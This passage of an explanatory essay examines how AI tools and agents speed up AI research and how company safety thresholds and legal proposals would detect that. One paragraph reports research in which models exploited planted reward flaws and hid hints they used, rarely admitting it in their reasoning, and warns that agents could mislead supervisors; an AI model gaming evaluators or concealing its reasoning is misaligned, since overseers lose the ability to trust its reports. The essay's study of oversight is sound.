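Keeping tools narrow preserves some understanding. People choose the goal and write the scoring function, so they know why the search is running. They can also limit what the search may change, as Google did in its tile-size search. A general agent with access to a whole codebase may have no such limits, and a reviewer may first have to find out what it changed.

A narrow search also limits how much people have to review. AlphaEvolve may try thousands of programs, but people need to review only the one they want to use. That work grows as a lab runs more searches. If 50 searches each return a result every two days, the staff have to understand 25 results a day, each in a different part of the system.

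However, narrow tools don't explain their results. A search can show that one data mixture gives a lower loss than another without showing why, so people can't predict whether the advantage will hold for a larger model. People may also come to choose research directions for convenience, because a tool can score them, though they would still know why they chose them.

General agents put more of these choices at risk. In Anthropic's index, Claude "leads" a piece of work if it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this definition doesn't require the person to understand the result. Claude would count as leading whether the supervisor understood the result or only checked the final score.

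### Agents that explain their work

Unlike AlphaChip or a simple optimizer, a general agent can answer people's questions. It can describe what it tried, suggest why a change helped and respond to follow-up questions at any level of detail. People who use an agent this way could understand more than they would from a narrow search. As a small sign of this, the two developers who questioned the AI about its code averaged 86 percent on the quiz.

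Developers already use AI to keep up with the code it writes. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Practitioners quoted in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) recommend setting aside time to rebuild understanding of AI-written code, sometimes with AI's help.

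Providing an explanation doesn't ensure that people understand what was built, though. The agent in the student experiment summarised its work and showed every edit for approval, yet its users understood their code less well. Those who accepted edits automatically tended to understand the least. People seem to learn more from having to work something out than from a summary they can skip.

Explanations can also be wrong. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25 percent of the time on average. In a further test, models learned to earn rewards by exploiting planted flaws. They did this almost every time, but in most settings they mentioned it in less than 2 percent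 of cases. These were older models and artificial tasks, but an agent that reaches a high score through a flaw in the evaluator could mislead its supervisors in the same way.

Written accounts of research can mislead readers even when no one deliberately hides anything. In ResearchArena, for example, automated reviewers overrated AI-written papers when they couldn't see the code and results.

In the earlier example, the 20 reviewers could cover all 334 weekly changes only if explanations cut the review time per change from 52 minutes to 14. If 5 percent of the explanations were wrong, the reviewers would receive about 17 misleading ones a week and have little time to spot them.

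People can check some explanations without trusting the agent. Suppose it claims that a kernel is faster because it fetches numbers from memory less often. An engineer can count the fetches, or predict that the advantage will disappear when the matrices are small enough to fit in fast memory, and test that. If her prediction is right, she has evidence for the explanation and knows something she can use elsewhere. This takes minutes for a kernel, but testing an explanation of why a full-size model behaves as it does may take another training run.

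## Which property safety thresholds and proposals measure

AI companies have promised stricter precautions once AI contributes enough to their own research, and some outsiders want laws to keep it from contributing that much. Some of these rules are triggered by how fast AI is improving, others by what a system can do without people, and one proposal would restrict the research itself. A company can therefore trigger one rule without triggering another.

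### Anthropic's test of speed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, sets two ways to meet its threshold for automated AI research. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). The second is "dramatic acceleration", which has three parts.

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate. The earlier rate has to be the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. The pace must also be double what the company would expect without such help.
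- Automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

The policy illustrates the doubling with a year in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a ninefold total gain. Doubling that rate means an 81-fold gain in a year. If compute still only triples, efficiency has to rise 27-fold, which would normally take three years.

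Doubling progress is therefore much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. The February version of Anthropic's policy referred to compressing two years of progress into one, and readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either one. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress. If it had meant productivity, the fourfold gain that staff reported in March would easily have met the threshold.

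The acceleration route doesn't depend on how general or autonomous the AI is. A company could cross the threshold with a hundred narrow tools or with one general agent.

### From "may imminently meet" to met

Anthropic's view of whether it had met the threshold changed quickly in the autumn of 2026, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compares three versions of the prospectus. In the first, from 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In the second, from 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the third, from 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

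Cotra had reached the same conclusion four days earlier, after reading METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. METR also reviewed the August risk report, which covered models up to 15 July. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to Zinner, though, most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

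The day before the third prospectus, Anthropic published a system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it wrote that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both documents can be right, because the system card is about a single model and the prospectus is about where the company expects its research to go. Using expectations also lets a company act earlier, since benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast, because the company doesn't specify in the prospectus which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

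Whether the threshold describes a model or a company's pace of progress also affects what Anthropic has promised to do. Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the threshold. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic's progress doubles while it judges that no single model has crossed the threshold, it is unclear whether either promise applies.

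At this threshold, the company also intends to keep logs of all critical AI development, have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models, test its models' alignment systematically and fund ambitious security research. None of these plans involves slowing down. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's obligation at this point as pursuing the relevant goals in its public safety roadmap, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments" in the policy.

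Companies can also change their own thresholds. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find a reason to ignore the crossing. It also predicts that companies will be more careful than their rules require when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold.

### An assistant, a researcher or a speed

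OpenAI's safety rules have addressed self-improvement since 2023. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, quoted in Transformer, warned of a "concentrated burst of capability gains" too fast for people to react to. The April 2025 version defined two levels for this risk.

A model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a research agent better than any human scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. High therefore measures a model's value as an assistant, while Critical measures either autonomous research ability or the speed of progress. The speed required for Critical is far above the one in Anthropic's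 threshold.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 has separate levels for speed and autonomy. The acceleration level is for AI that has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the automation level is for AI that can do, at a comparable cost, all the work of any Google team devoted to improving AI. The February 2025 version gave twice the rate of 2020 to 2024 as an example of substantial acceleration.

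These speeds are better understood as warnings that people have less time to prepare for the next AI model. None of them marks the point at which acceleration sustains itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, even a fivefold pace can depend on growing staff and compute. A company's feedback loop could also become self-sustaining before the pace had doubled, because the effects take time to build up.

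A safety threshold that measures only full automation of research would give a late warning. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the danger from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the argument inadequate, partly because Anthropic overlooked that research could accelerate substantially before AI automated all of it.

### Laws that would restrict a property

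Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes legal limits on AI in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He is most worried about systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, which he argues could replace people and escape their control. He thinks systems with only one or two of these properties can be useful tools. He would make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three, and set stricter safety requirements for systems with more of these properties. He would also cap the computation used to train any model at 10²⁷ operations and limit how fast a finished model may run.

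The compute cap is simple to state, but better algorithms would weaken it. In the example from Anthropic's policy, training becomes three times as efficient in an ordinary year, so a model trained at the cap would match one that needed three times the cap a year earlier. At the doubled pace, it would match one that needed 27 times the cap. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap or accept that it permits more capable models each year.

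The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, wants to close this gap by limiting the research as well. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), it proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap and well below what leading companies already use. It would also restrict research that makes AI training more efficient, whether people or AI systems do it.

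Such a rule would cover an advance like the transformer even if a person thought of it without help from AI, but it would be hard to enforce. The treaty would monitor clusters with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, while the five-minute experiments in Karpathy's autoresearch run on one GPU. Inspectors would need other ways to find small experiments, and they would have to decide when ordinary work to speed up software counts as AI research.

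On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a third kind of limit, a mandatory waiting period. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic now keeps any newly trained model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. People could use that time to study a model before it helps build the next one.

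This rule limits how soon one round can follow another. If each round takes three months and multiplies a gain by 1.2, the gain would grow about 4.3-fold over two years. Adding a 14-day wait to each round would cut that growth to about 3.5-fold, and a 90-day wait would cut it to about 2.1-fold. The real effect would be smaller, because older models could continue the research during the wait.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan puts too much trust in the regulator. He also argues that when rules target the largest companies, those companies can write the rules and shut out competitors. The first objection applies at least as strongly to MIRI's treaty, which would give its inspectors more power than Amodei's regulator would have.

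### A company that doubles its pace with narrow tools

A hypothetical company has ten research tools, including kernel optimizers, a data-mixture search and an experiment ranker, and none can do another's job. People choose every question, interpret the results and approve every change. The company adds staff and chips at its usual rate, but its models begin to improve twice as fast, probably because of the tools.

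| Rule | What it tests for | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement of research staff | An autonomous workforce | No |
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Speed, plausibly due to AI | Yes, unless the gains seem likely to run out |
| OpenAI, High | The value of an assistant | Unclear |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman researcher or a fivefold speed | No |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Speed due to AI | Probably |
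| Google DeepMind, automation | An autonomous research team | No |
| Aguirre's limits | Autonomy, generality and intelligence together, plus compute | Not to the tools, though the cap may stop the next model |
| MIRI's treaty | Efficiency research and training compute | Yes, before the pace doubles |
| Amodei's waiting period | Time since a frontier model finished training | Only to tools that run on the new model |

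Anthropic's rule fits the case best, but its third part allows an exemption. A company whose narrow tools had nearly stopped producing gains could honestly say that it expects no further acceleration. The exemption is sensible if that forecast is right, but the company would be making the forecast about itself and would have a strong interest in the answer.

OpenAI's High level is hard to apply to a set of tools because it concerns one model's effect on researchers. If ten tools each make progress 7.2 percent faster and the gains multiply, they double the pace (1.072¹⁰ ≈ 2). An evaluator who looked at each tool separately would find only modest improvements. Google DeepMind would face the same problem if it attributed the acceleration to each model separately.

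Tests for an autonomous researcher don't flag a company that doubles its research pace with narrow tools, and there is a good reason for this. The company's staff know what they asked each tool to do, and the work stops if they stop. They have half as long to prepare for each advance, which is serious, but they can respond by slowing down or hiring more reviewers. If a system runs the whole research loop without people, they may not notice that they need to respond. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for halting development at the Critical level until suitable safeguards have been specified. Because a halt is expensive, it makes sense to reserve it for the more dangerous case. A rule based on speed alone would also have treated the faster progress that reasoning models brought in 2024 as an emergency.

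Another advantage of Aguirre's proposal is that an inspector can check a system's permissions and range of tasks before anyone switches it on. By contrast, a company needs months of results to learn that its pace has doubled, and those results are open to dispute, as the wide range of METR's estimates for Anthropic shows. Exempting narrow tools would also let people keep using them for medicine, engineering and science.

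This defence works only while people actually direct the tools. If the company drops enough of its approvals, the pipeline may become an agent even though every tool in it would still pass inspection as narrow. To detect this, an inspector would have to test the whole pipeline, for instance with planted proposals. Even if the company keeps its approvals, its staff may be unable to follow twice as many results. None of the rules in the table tests whether people understand what they approve. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would test this, and they would apply to this company as soon as its staff could no longer explain their own work, regardless of its pace of research.
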